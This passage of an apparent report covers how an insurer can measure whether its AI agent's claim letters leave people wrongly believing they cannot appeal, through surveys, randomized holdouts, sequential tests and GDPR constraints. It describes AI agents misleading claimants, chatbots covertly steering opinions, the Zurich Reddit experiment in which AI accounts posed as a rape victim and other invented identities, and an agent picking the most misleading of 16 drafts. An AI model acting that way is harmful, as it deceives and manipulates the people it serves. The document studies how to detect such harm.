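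High ratings don't prove that an agent changed anything. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI or another person, or got no advice. Participants rated the AI as more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisors, but donation decisions did not differ between the three conditions. An insurer that treated a "convincing" rating as a sign of influence would have raised a false alarm.

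### Errors in direct answers

Asking about the fact avoids these problems but can change the belief. Claimants who are asked "Can this decision be appealed?" may guess that it can, and some will reread the letter to check. Suppose the firm surveys the same people on day 3 and day 14, and half of those who were mistaken find the right answer because of the first survey. On day 14 only 7% of the people surveyed are mistaken, compared with 14% of claimants who were never surveyed, and the insurer wrongly concludes that its letters are clear.

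The insurer can avoid this by asking a different random sample each time. Comparing the samples shows how the share of mistaken claimants changed, but not which claimants changed their minds. The insurer can also check whether the survey affects behaviour. If 14.5% of the 2,000 people it invited appeal, compared with 11.5% of everyone else, the survey prompted about 60 appeals. That is good for those claimants, but the insurer should leave them out when it later measures the agent's effect.

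People may also give the answer they think the questioner wants. If a third of the mistaken claimants said "yes" because it sounds like the right answer, the measured error rate would be about 9.3% instead of 14%. The same habit would lower the plain-notice figure from 10% to 6.7%, so the agent's apparent effect would shrink from 4 percentage points to 2.7.

To detect guessing, the firm can show some respondents a list of possible next steps that includes one that doesn't exist, such as paying for a second assessor. Anyone who ticks it is probably guessing, so the share who do gives a rough idea of how common guessing is. The closing notice then has to tell everyone shown the list that this step isn't real, or the survey itself will have created a false belief.

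Other claimants have no belief to report. Someone who put the letter in a drawer may make up an answer when asked. Suppose 12% say "no" and 20% say "don't know". If the firm removed the "don't know" option and half of those who had chosen it said "no" instead, the share of claimants who appear mistaken would rise to 22%. Removing the option would account for the entire 10-point increase, which is more than twice the agent's effect. The firm should therefore keep the option and use the same wording for the agent's claimants and those who received the plain notice.

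Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to think before answering and to be honest. A simple reward of £5 for the right answer encourages people to sound certain, so the firm needs a payment that depends on the probability they report. Let *q* be the reported probability that an appeal is possible, and let *x* be 1 if it is possible and 0 if it isn't. The firm pays

$$£5 \times \left(1 - (q - x)^2\right)$$

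For someone whose real belief is *b*, the expected payment is

$$£5 \times \left(1 - b(1-q)^2 - (1-b)q^2\right)$$

The slope of the expected payment with respect to the reported probability *q* is 10(*b* − *q*), so the expected payment is highest when *q* equals the person's actual belief *b*. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that she can appeal expects £3.95 if she reports 30%, but only £3.50 if she reports zero out of anger at the insurer.

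However, a reward for accuracy encourages people to look up the right answer in the letter. Asking by phone and allowing little time would help, though it might confuse people who need longer to think. Rewarding accuracy isn't possible for the question about influence, because nobody knows how much the agent changed a particular claimant's view.

### Claimants who do not answer

Suppose 600 of the 2,000 people answer, which is 30%, and 72 of them (12%) wrongly think they cannot appeal. If *r* is the share who answer, *m* the share of those who are mistaken and *u* the unknown share among the rest, then

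$$\text{true share} = r \times m + (1 - r) \times u$$

The survey establishes only the first part, 0.30 × 0.12, or 3.6%. The true share is 3.6% if none of the other 70% are mistaken and 73.6% if all of them are. Without further assumptions, any figure in between is possible, even if everyone who answered did so honestly.

The width of this range equals the share of people who didn't answer, so a larger survey doesn't reduce it. With 600 answers, the 12% has a sampling error of about 2.6 percentage points either way. Inviting all 40,000 claimants would nearly eliminate that error, but the range would be just as wide if 70% still didn't answer.

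| Assumption about those who do not answer | True share of mistaken claimants |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6% to 73.6% |
| They are at least as likely to be mistaken as those who answer | 12% to 73.6% |
| They are between half and three times as likely to be mistaken | 7.8% to 28.8% |
| They are equally likely to be mistaken | 12% |

Reporting only the 12% relies on the last assumption, which is doubtful here. People who ignore surveys may also ignore letters from insurers, which would make them more likely to be mistaken. But claimants busy preparing an appeal may have no time for a survey, and they know their rights. For the true share to be 14%, the figure used earlier, 14.9% of the people who didn't answer would have to be mistaken. For it to be 10%, the same as after the plain notice, 9.1% of them would have to be. Both are plausible, so this survey can't show whether the agent did any harm.

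Anyone who has already appealed knows that appealing is possible, so the insurer's records can narrow the range a little. If 6% of the people who didn't answer had appealed by day 14, the upper limit would fall from 73.6% to 69.4%. The firm can also use its records to adjust for differences in claim size or written language between people who answered and people who didn't, but not for differences in how carefully they read the letter.

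The firm can directly test whether people who are reluctant to answer differ from those who answer readily by offering a random half of the sample £10 to take part, whatever they answer. Suppose 30% answer without the payment and 12% of them are mistaken, while 50% answer with it and 15% of them are mistaken. The mistaken respondents are then 3.6% of everyone invited without the payment and 7.5% of everyone invited with it. If the money didn't put anyone off or change anyone's answer, it brought in an extra 20% of the people invited, of whom (7.5 − 3.6) / 20, or 19.5%, were mistaken. The people who needed the payment were then more often mistaken than those who answered without it, so the 12% was too low.

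The firm can also follow up with people who didn't answer. It chooses 200 of the 1,400 at random and tries repeatedly to reach them by phone. Suppose it reaches 120 and finds 24 mistaken. The share of the 200 who are mistaken is then at least 12%, if none of the other 80 are, and at most 52%, if all of them are. Applying these limits to everyone who didn't answer the original survey, and leaving sampling error aside, narrows the range for the true share to between 12% and 40%. The calls should use the same questions as the survey, although some people may answer differently by phone than on a form.

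Even this range is far too wide to check a limit of two percentage points. To do that, the insurer has to assume that non-respondents differ from respondents in the same way whether they received the agent's letter or the plain notice. The errors would then largely cancel when it compares the groups. But the agent's letters can make this assumption false. If they leave some claimants wrongly believing that their case is closed, those people may throw the survey away, and the survey will miss the mistakes it was meant to count. A lower response rate after the agent's letters would be a warning sign, but equal rates wouldn't rule the problem out, because a friendlier letter could persuade as many well-informed claimants to answer as the false belief put off.

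## Showing that the agent caused the change

Suppose the insurer's survey works well and finds that 14% of the agent's claimants wrongly think they cannot appeal. To measure the agent's belief effect, the insurer has to send some claimants the plain notice instead, because the 14% may include people who would have thought this anyway. All figures for the insurer in this section are invented.

### One claimant, two histories

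The standard account of the problem comes from Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. For a person *u*, let $Y_t(u)$ be the outcome after a treatment and $Y_c(u)$ the outcome after the alternative. The causal effect on that person is

$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

This is the belief effect in different notation if the outcome is what a claimant believes on day 14, the treatment is the agent's letter, and the alternative is the plain notice. The insurer can observe only one of the two terms, because a claimant who received the agent's letter did not also spend the same two weeks with only the notice. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Better measurement doesn't solve it, because even a perfect mind-reading device would show the insurer only what the claimant believed after the letter, not what they would have believed after the notice.

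People often get around the problem by making an assumption. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on concludes that the switch did it because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Holland notes that they would be less sure if the light had been flickering on its own. Researchers who test the same person twice, first with the alternative and then with the treatment, similarly assume that the response to the alternative doesn't depend on when it is given, and that receiving it doesn't change the response to the treatment. Both assumptions usually hold for a light switch, but the second fails for a claimant who reads the notice first, because she then knows she can appeal and will read the agent's letter differently.

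The other solution is to give up on the individual and ask about the average effect in a group:

$$E(Y_t - Y_c) = E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$$

The two averages on the right-hand side can come from different groups of people, as long as the groups are alike, so nobody has to experience both histories.

### What random assignment does

Groups that form in the ordinary course of business usually differ. Suppose the agent handles small claims and sends its own letters, while staff handle large claims and send the plain notice. Suppose also that people with small claims read less carefully, so 14% of them end up mistaken whichever letter they get, compared with 8% of people with large claims. If we compared the two groups, the agent's letters would appear to raise the share of mistaken people by 6 percentage points, even though they have no effect.

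Errors of this kind can be far larger than the effect in question. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) considers a hypothetical online ad that costs half a cent per viewer and earns $30 per sale, so it breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the advertiser aimed it at people who were already 10% more likely to buy, a comparison with people who didn't see it would show a difference 600 times as large as the ad's real effect. That figure is correct only if 10% means ten percentage points. If it means a tenth more than a purchase rate of 5%, the difference would still be 30 times the real effect.

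Assigning claimants by coin flip prevents this, because the result doesn't depend on the size of the claim, how patient the claimant is or whether they have a cousin who is a lawyer. The two groups then differ only by chance, and chance differences shrink as the groups grow. Randomisation balances even the features that nobody has recorded or thought of, which statistical adjustment can't correct for. The coin flips in Anthropic's trial with analysts served the same purpose.

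The insurer has to keep every claimant in the group the coin flip assigned them to, including those who never opened their letter. If it dropped them, and the agent's subject line had put off the least attentive readers, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. A similar problem could have arisen in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), where software assigned each participant on arrival to a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Participants assigned to a human were less likely to get a partner, because a human persuader had to be available. The researchers checked that this did not account for the AI's advantage.

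### Three designs

The simplest design is a permanent holdout group. Each month the insurer sends the plain notice to, say, 10% of claimants chosen at random and lets the agent write to the rest. Comparing the two groups gives the agent's whole effect relative to the notice, which is what the group constraint limits. Because the comparison runs continuously, it can also detect a change in that effect after an update. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. An insurer that changes its agent's model therefore can't rely on last year's result. The main objection to a holdout is that it deliberately gives some people a different service, and whether that is acceptable is partly an ethical question.

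The insurer can also let the agent write to everyone but vary its wording at random. Half the letters might contain "our review is complete" and half "you can still appeal". If the two groups then differ in their beliefs, the difference points to a phrase that the insurer can remove the same day. A holdout, by contrast, would show only that something about the agent is misleading people. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied the format in their study of political persuasion. Some participants talked with a model and others only read a 200-word message by the same model. The conversations were 41% more persuasive for one model and 52% more for another. Varying the wording compares the agent only with itself, so it would not reveal a problem if both wordings misled 4% of claimants.

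The insurer could combine the two. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) gave about 4,000 Americans information on past inflation, a conversation with an AI about inflation and their finances, both, or neither. This let them separate the effects of the facts and the conversation. The conversation changed how people's expectations affected their spending but left their understanding of economic concepts largely the same. For the insurer, the most useful extra group would receive the agent's letter with the plain notice enclosed on its own sheet. If only 10% of that group were mistaken, the separate sheet would fix the problem. If 14% were, the agent's text would be overriding the notice.

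A staggered introduction suits an insurer that can't assign claimants individually to the notice or the agent. An insurer with 20 regional offices might switch four randomly chosen offices from the notice to the agent each month. Until the fifth month, some offices use the agent and others don't, and comparing them within the same month allows for holidays and news stories. Every region eventually gets the agent, which makes this design easier to defend to managers. But the comparison ends once the last offices switch, and with only 20 offices, a single flood could make the groups differ.

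### The number of people needed

Even with perfect random assignment, two groups will differ a little by chance. If the effect is *d*, measured in standard deviations (the usual spread of answers between people), the chance error in the difference between two groups of *n* people is about $\sqrt{2/n}$. By convention, a trial reports an effect when the difference exceeds 1.96 times this error, which limits false alarms to 5%. To find a real effect in 80% of trials, the effect has to be another 0.84 errors above that line. So $d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{2/n}$, or

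$$n \text{ per group} = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

The square in the denominator makes small effects very expensive. An effect half as large requires four times as many people.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment from November 2026 that found both a large and a tiny effect. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's existing view. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

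| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a yes-or-no policy question (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| People per group needed to detect the change in attitude | about 13,600 | about 121 |

The last row comes from the formula. Three equal groups would have had about 1,050 people each, which is plenty to detect the effect of the overt conversation. A simple comparison between groups of that size can reliably detect effects down to about 0.12. It would put the covert effect between −0.05 and 0.12, although adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would narrow this range. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that covert persuasion had a much smaller effect than the overt conversation, but weaker evidence on whether it had any effect at all.

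Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk of AI to democracies, because they put people into overtly persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on its users. The overt conversation came last, which may explain part of the gap between the overt and covert effects. But even if the overt effect had faded within a month as much as the effect in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would still have been about four times as large as the covert one.

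Others had already suspected such a gap. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that when one campaign in the 2026 US midterms used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of them replied. Tadepalli also points out that Republicans bought about 90% of the AI-generated ads and then did worse than the polls predicted. This second argument is much weaker, because an election happens only once, with no comparison group to show what would have happened without the ads. The ads might have won Republicans a point while other events lost them five.

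It is unclear how far the result applies to other topics. Participants already had a view on the policy, and the chatbot argued against it. A claimant often has no view on whether she can appeal, and learns about it from the insurer, the one company that should know. The chatbot also had to wait for the subject to come up, while every refusal letter raises the question of appeal. Claimants are also more likely to be attentive, because they want to know what happened to their money.

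Covert steering has had larger effects where people choose between unfamiliar options, as in the trial of advisors with hidden objectives that Nonalgorithmic summarises. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose an e-book from a real catalogue, sometimes with the help of a chatbot that promoted certain titles, either covertly or under a "Sponsored" label. The promotion changed which books people chose, but it did not significantly change how many kept their book when they could swap it for a dollar, so they seem to have valued the promoted books as much as the others.

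### How long the insurer waits

The insurer's limit is a rise of two percentage points, from 10% to 12%. For two percentages $p_1$ and $p_2$ the formula becomes

$$n \text{ per group} = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

which gives about 3,840 answers per group. If 30% of people respond, the research firm has to contact about 12,800 people in each. The wait depends on how many claimants receive the notice. The table assumes that the firm contacts claimants on day 14 and allows a week for answers.

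| Share of claimants in the holdout group | Days to assign 12,800 people to it | Days until the result | Extra claimants misled by then, if the effect is 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | 40 | 540 |
| 25% | 38 | 59 | 1,190 |
| 10% | 96 | 117 | 2,810 |
| 5% | 192 | 213 | 5,400 |

With half of claimants in the holdout group, the result arrives before anyone's 60 days to appeal are over, so the insurer can send everyone in the trial a correction in time. With 10% in the holdout, the deadline has already passed for about 1,370 of the extra mistaken claimants when the result arrives. Surveying all of the agent's claimants, rather than only as many as are in the holdout, would shorten the wait for a result with the 10% holdout from 96 days to about 50. No survey could shorten it much further, because the small holdout limits precision. A small holdout therefore exposes more people to a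 bad agent, even though it looks cautious to someone who trusts the agent.

Larger effects can be detected much sooner. If the agent raises the share to 14%, about 1,030 answers per group are enough, and the result is available after 26 days with an even split.

Proving that an agent keeps to the limit is harder than detecting that it has an effect. If the true rise is one point, the insurer has to distinguish it from a rise of two points, which takes about 14,700 answers per group. At a 30% response rate, that means contacting nearly two and a half months' worth of claimants. If the true rise is exactly two points, no number of answers will prove that the agent keeps to the limit. Random assignment also doesn't solve the problem of non-response, because it determines who gets which letter but not who answers the survey.

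The insurer could count appeals instead of running the survey, but it would need far more claimants because false beliefs change the appeal rate so little. Detecting a rise in false beliefs from 10% to 14% would take about 57,100 claimants per group, compared with about 3,440 people contacted for the survey. The insurer would wait nearly five months for the result, including the 60-day appeal period.

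### Lift tests in advertising

Advertisers run such comparisons routinely. Google's *About Brand Lift* describes a tool that surveys people on YouTube who saw an ad and people who were eligible to see it but didn't. The difference between the two groups' answers is the lift. Google says that detecting a lift of 2 points takes about 4,100 to 11,000 responses in total, a range that includes the insurer's 7,680. Detecting a lift of 1 point takes 20,000 to 45,000 responses, and half a point takes up to 180,000.

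These tests are a useful precedent, but the insurer should be stricter. Google uses 80% confidence intervals, so an ad that does nothing has a one in ten chance of appearing to work. That error rate is acceptable for allocating an advertising budget, but less so for deciding whether an agent breaks a safety rule. Google also labels a finished study without a significant result "No lift detected", which an advertiser can easily misread as proof that the ad had no effect.

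Results about behaviour are much less precise. Lewis and Rao analysed experiments on 25 ad campaigns by large US retailers and financial firms. In a typical retail campaign, customers spent an average of $7 over two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75, because most bought nothing and a few bought a lot. To earn a healthy 25% return, the ads had to raise spending by 35 cents per person. That is an effect of 0.0047 standard deviations, for which the formula above gives about 720,000 people per group. Lewis and Rao calculate that an experiment with 200,000 people in total would miss this effect 74% of the time. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), reports that the median confidence interval for a campaign's return was over 100 percentage points wide, so a firm could spend a great deal on a careful experiment and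 still not know whether its ads made or lost money.

The insurer's problem is easier, since a rise from 10% to 12% is an effect of about 0.064. But significant results from small trials also exaggerate the effect, as Lewis and Rao mention. If the insurer gets 600 answers a month from each group, the difference has to reach about 3.5 percentage points to be significant. A true rise of 2 points will produce a significant result in only about one month in five, and each of those results will overstate the rise by at least three quarters.

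### Checking the results repeatedly

A monitor should raise the alarm as soon as possible, so the insurer will want to check the results every day. Ordinary tests don't allow this, because their 5% false alarm rate applies to a single check. Checking a growing set of answers at five evenly spaced times, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the rate to about 14%. Running a separate test on new answers each month gives a harmless agent a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

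*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated survey experiments with no real effect and checked the results after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. Ordinary tests raised false alarms far too often, while the rate for a test designed for continuous checking stayed below 5%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) had developed such tests for companies that compare two versions of a web page and want to stop as soon as one looks better. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that Adobe offers its business customers and reports the results of trying it on thousands of real experiments.

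A simple test of this kind works like a series of fair bets. The insurer pairs each answer from the agent's group with one from the holdout group, and keeps only the pairs in which exactly one person is mistaken. If the agent has no effect, that person is equally likely to come from either group. The insurer starts with an imaginary £1 and multiplies it by 1.1 whenever the mistaken person received the agent's letter, and by 0.9 whenever they received the notice.

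If the agent has no effect, these bets break even on average. The chance that the pot ever reaches £20 is then at most one in twenty, because otherwise someone could profit from fair bets by stopping at £20. The insurer can therefore check the pot as often as it likes and raise the alarm at £20, and an agent with no effect will have at most a 5% chance of ever triggering it.

If the agent raises the share of mistaken claimants to 12%, the pot tends to grow and reaches £20 after about 3,000 answers per group on average. At 14%, it takes about 1,000. The insurer doesn't have to guess the size of the effect beforehand to get this shorter wait. But the wait varies widely. At 12%, roughly one run in ten takes more than twice the average.

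The pot also reacts slowly to change. After 10,000 pairs without an effect, it has typically shrunk to about £0.0001. If an update then makes the agent misleading, the pot has to grow about 200,000-fold to set off the alarm. The insurer can start again with £1 each month, but that creates twelve chances of a false alarm each year. Raising the threshold to £240 keeps the total chance of a false alarm over the year at 5%. Detecting a rise to 12% then takes about 5,400 answers per group, which the insurer can collect in a month only if it splits claimants evenly and surveys nearly all of them.

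### Effects that spread between people

The notation $Y_t(u)$ assumes that a person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. But neighbours compare letters after a flood. A woman who received the notice may tell a neighbour who received the agent's letter that he can appeal, or he may convince her that there is no point. Suppose a fifth of each group adopt the belief of someone in the other group. The share of mistaken claimants would then be 13.2% with the agent and 10.8% with the notice, and the measured effect would fall from 4 percentage points to 2.4. The agent would look safer because its mistakes had spread to people who never received its letters. Google warns advertisers about a similar problem, when people in the control group have already seen the ad elsewhere.

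The insurer can reduce this by assigning whole towns to one letter or the other, since people mostly talk to those nearby. But people in the same town resemble each other, so each additional answer from a town adds less information. With 40 answers per town and a correlation of 0.02 between answers from the same town, the insurer needs 78% more answers, or about 6,800 per group.

No holdout is possible when an agent publishes something for everyone to read. Anyone could read the blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, so there was no randomly chosen group without access to it. A researcher could still show the post to half of a group of volunteers and ask all of them about Shambaugh. This would measure the effect of reading the post, but not how many people read it, heard about it from others or came across a rebuttal first.

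### Averages that hide harm

A group average can also hide people whom the agent misled. *What's the Harm?* (2022) derives the narrowest possible range for the share of people harmed, given what is known about them beforehand.

Suppose 10% of claimants are mistaken with the agent and 10% with the notice. The agent could then have misled anywhere from 0% to 10% of claimants. But the insurer also knows which claimants handle their claims online, where they can ask the agent questions, and which receive letters by post.

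| | Mistaken after the notice | Mistaken after the agent's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Online (half of claimants) | 12% | 6% |
| By post (half of claimants) | 8% | 14% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

The share rises by 6 points among postal claimants, so the agent must have misled at least 6% of them. That is 3% of all claimants, or 1,200 people a month. The upper limit remains 10%, because the agent could also have misled some online claimants while helping a larger number of them.

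The insurer can't look at every group this closely. If 1,600 claimants a month receive their letters in translation, contacting enough of them to detect a 2-point rise would take 16 months. If the insurer tests 20 groups separately, it should expect about one false alarm even when the agent is harmless. Google advises advertisers whose ad shows no overall lift to check for lift within age, gender or device groups, which can easily produce a chance finding. The insurer would do better to choose a few groups in advance, such as people who read the agent's language poorly, and to confirm any surprising result with new claimants.

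Even a perfect trial can't show which individuals the agent misled. If 14% of people are mistaken with the agent and 10% with the notice, the agent may have caused between 29% (4 in 14) and all of the mistakes made with it. Without further evidence about her own case, a claimant who missed her deadline and seeks compensation can therefore show only that the probability that the agent misled her is between 29% and 100%.

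## Privacy and consent of the people monitored

The insurer's claimants didn't choose to deal with an agent, and they may not know that anyone is measuring its effect on them. To measure that effect, the insurer has to record or infer what they think, and claimants negotiating a settlement have good reason to hide that. All figures for the insurer in this section are invented.

### What each signal requires

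| Signal | What the insurer needs | What else it may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on messages | The agent's letters and the claim records behind them | Little that it doesn't already know |
| Analysis of replies | Claimants' personal correspondence | Illnesses, debts, family quarrels, what relatives think |
| Surveys | Contact details and answers | What people believe, in their own words |
| Later behaviour | Linked records of refusals, letters, appeals and payments | How each person behaves in a dispute |

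Checks on messages intrude least on privacy. The insurer can even use made-up claimants for the test that changes one fact in a file.

A survey is the most direct way to ask people about their beliefs, but they know they are answering one and can ignore it. Someone who writes "my daughter says there's no point" probably doesn't expect software to estimate the daughter's beliefs from that sentence, and the daughter doesn't know about it at all. Surveys are therefore often better for privacy than analysing replies, even though people are asked for more.

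### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including an estimate that a particular insurance claimant has a 40% chance of being mistaken about appeals. The GDPR still covers the estimate if her name is replaced with a code that the insurer can match to her.

An organisation needs a lawful basis for using such data. Consent has to be free, and a claimant waiting for money may not feel able to refuse. The insurance contract covers handling her claim, but probably not studying what she believes afterwards. The insurer would therefore most likely rely on its legitimate interests. It would have to show that it needs the data for a good reason and that claimants' interests don't outweigh its own. Claimants could also object. If a survey of 2,000 people would answer the question, the insurer would struggle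 to justify analysing everyone's letters.

The GDPR also allows an organisation to use data only for purposes compatible with the one it collected them for. It treats statistics as compatible, subject to safeguards, and the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft reform discussed by the member states' governments, reaffirms this. Statistics here means aggregate figures that nobody uses to make decisions about particular people. A monthly estimate of the share of mistaken claimants qualifies, but the insurer needs a separate justification to pick out the 3,000 people who sent resigned replies and remind them of their rights, even though the reminder helps them.

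Software that reads a person's reply and estimates whether they will appeal is probably engaged in profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their behaviour or reliability. The GDPR allows profiling but restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect people. Automatically making lower offers to people who seem likely to give up would probably count as such a decision, whereas sending a reminder hardly would.

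The strictest rules cover information about political opinions, religious beliefs, health and a few other sensitive subjects. An organisation may use this information only under a specific exception, such as explicit consent, and a legitimate interest alone is not enough. The rules cover a statement like "I'm too ill to fight you", which mentions the person's health, but not "I cannot appeal". If an agent canvasses voters, the monitored beliefs are themselves political opinions.

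These rules also cover inferences. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* gives the example of a political opinion inferred from browsing history. A monitor that labelled a gloomy reply as a sign of depression would create health data. A leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's planned reform, would have protected only data that directly reveal such information. The Commission removed this change before publishing its proposal in November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*.

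In early December 2026 the GDPR reform was still a proposal. The member states agreed their position on 21 October. They want to keep the current definition of personal data but allow the use of sensitive data for training AI, with safeguards (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). They would also let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interests, with a right to object (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Rudl expected the European Parliament to agree its position in February, but Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation, reports in *Digital Omnibus* (7 December) that a split in the largest party group has paused the Parliament's talks.

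A separate reform of the EU's AI Act has gone further, with the Council giving it final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The deal behind the reform includes a legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias. This might help an insurer check whether its agent misleads one ethnic group more than others, but it would not give the insurer a general right to record what people think.

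### The experiment on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used the forum to test how persuasive AI is, without telling the forum's users. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments that the researchers' AI accounts had posted in 1,515 threads.

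For each post, the system wrote 16 possible replies, a language model chose the best one, and an account posted it after a random delay. One of the system's three versions tailored replies to the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which other models had inferred from the user's earlier posts. Another used a model trained on comments that had previously earned deltas.

The AI claimed an identity or experience of its own in 43% of the comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of the personas, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

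The researchers measured persuasion by counting deltas. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 per account. A delta is better evidence than most proxy signals because users award it to report publicly that they changed their minds. But some people change their minds without awarding one, and some users may award one out of politeness. A delta also doesn't show whether the new opinion lasted, or whether a human's comment would have had the same effect. The public archive doesn't identify which version wrote each comment, so readers can't use it to tell whether tailoring helped.

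The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and told users on 26 April. The users had invited people to change their minds, but they objected that the researchers had profiled them without consent and had used invented personal histories to win arguments. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) quotes the moderators as writing that people don't come to the forum "to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented upon". The experiment also broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, worried that users would stop trusting that they were talking to people.

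The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but defended the study. They said that they had checked every comment for harm before it was posted, that the question was important, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible.

The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. After the moderators complained, the principal investigator received a formal warning. The university also called the risks minimal and said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The researchers later decided not to publish, and the committee said it would adopt stricter reviews and consult online communities before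 such experiments.

### Random comparisons without consent

Other researchers have obtained participants' consent to study AI persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants agreed to take part but were not told whether their partner was human. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers warned participants beforehand that some information might be inaccurate, and corrected the false claims before participants left. People can therefore consent to a study without knowing every detail of it.

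The Zurich researchers were right that people may behave differently when they know they are in a study. That is a reason to study persuasion in a natural setting, but it doesn't justify posing as a rape victim.

The insurer has a better case for randomly assigning claimants to the agent's letter or the plain notice without getting each one's consent. It doesn't disguise the sender of either letter, and it could send either one to everybody without running a trial. Requiring consent to compare the letters, but not to switch all 40,000 claimants to the agent overnight, would discourage the insurer from finding out whether the agent does harm.

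In one respect, though, claimants are worse off than the Reddit users, who had asked for arguments and could leave the forum. Claimants need a decision from this particular insurer. The comparison is therefore acceptable only if both letters give them the information they are owed, the insurer doesn't yet know which letter is worse, and it can correct mistakes before the deadline for appeals. Someone independent should check these conditions in advance. Once the results show that the agent misleads more people, the insurer has to stop using that version, even if more data would be useful.

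The insurer should also announce publicly that it compares letters, and let people opt out. If people opt out before the random assignment, the two groups remain comparable, but the result doesn't cover those who opted out.

Requiring everyone to opt in would make detection much slower. If 20% of claimants agreed to take part and 60% of them answered the survey, detecting a rise in the share of mistaken claimants from 10% to 12% would take 69 days with an even split, compared with 40 days without the opt-in. By then the first participants would have missed their 60-day deadline. The result would also describe only people who agree to take part in studies, and they may read letters more carefully than the rest.

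### Using predictions to persuade

An insurer could use a model that predicts how a letter will change beliefs to catch misleading letters before they go out. The agent could also use the model to find the most misleading letter. The Zurich system similarly ranked 16 drafts and posted the top-ranked one.

Suppose the agent writes 16 letters, each of which would leave a different share of claimants mistaken. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of these shares, and $r$ the correlation between the model's predictions and the true shares. If both roughly follow a normal distribution, choosing the draft with the highest prediction raises the expected share by

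$$1.77 \times r \times \sigma$$

The 1.77 is the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean. With an average share of 14%, a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and a correlation of 0.6, the chosen letter would leave about 16.1% of claimants mistaken, or some 850 more people a month. Choosing the draft with the lowest prediction would reduce the share to 11.9%. Both choices use the same model, so a more accurate one would be both more useful and more dangerous.

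Survey answers can also be used to train a model to persuade people. In their study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues used conversations from their first experiment to train models to be more persuasive, then tested those models in the second. All their participants had consented to take part. But claimants who answer an insurer's survey about whether they understood a letter have not agreed to let the insurer use their answers to train a model to write more discouraging letters.

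The AI Act offers some protection against this. As Jaidka and Ahmed note, it bans purposefully manipulative techniques that materially distort behaviour and impair informed decisions. But the ban may not cover an agent that learns to discourage appeals without anyone intending it.

The simplest precaution is not to build the model. The insurer can check its group constraint without it, but then it learns that a letter is misleading only after claimants have read it.

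### Safeguards and their cost

Under separate custody, the outside firm that runs the survey also keeps any prediction model, and the insurer receives only the results. The agent must not have access to the predictions. Separate custody slows investigations. If staff need a week to get permission to see the replies behind an alarm, the agent writes to about 9,300 more claimants in that time and, at 4 extra mistakes per 100 people, misleads about 370 of them. The insurer can reduce this harm by pausing the agent while staff wait for permission.

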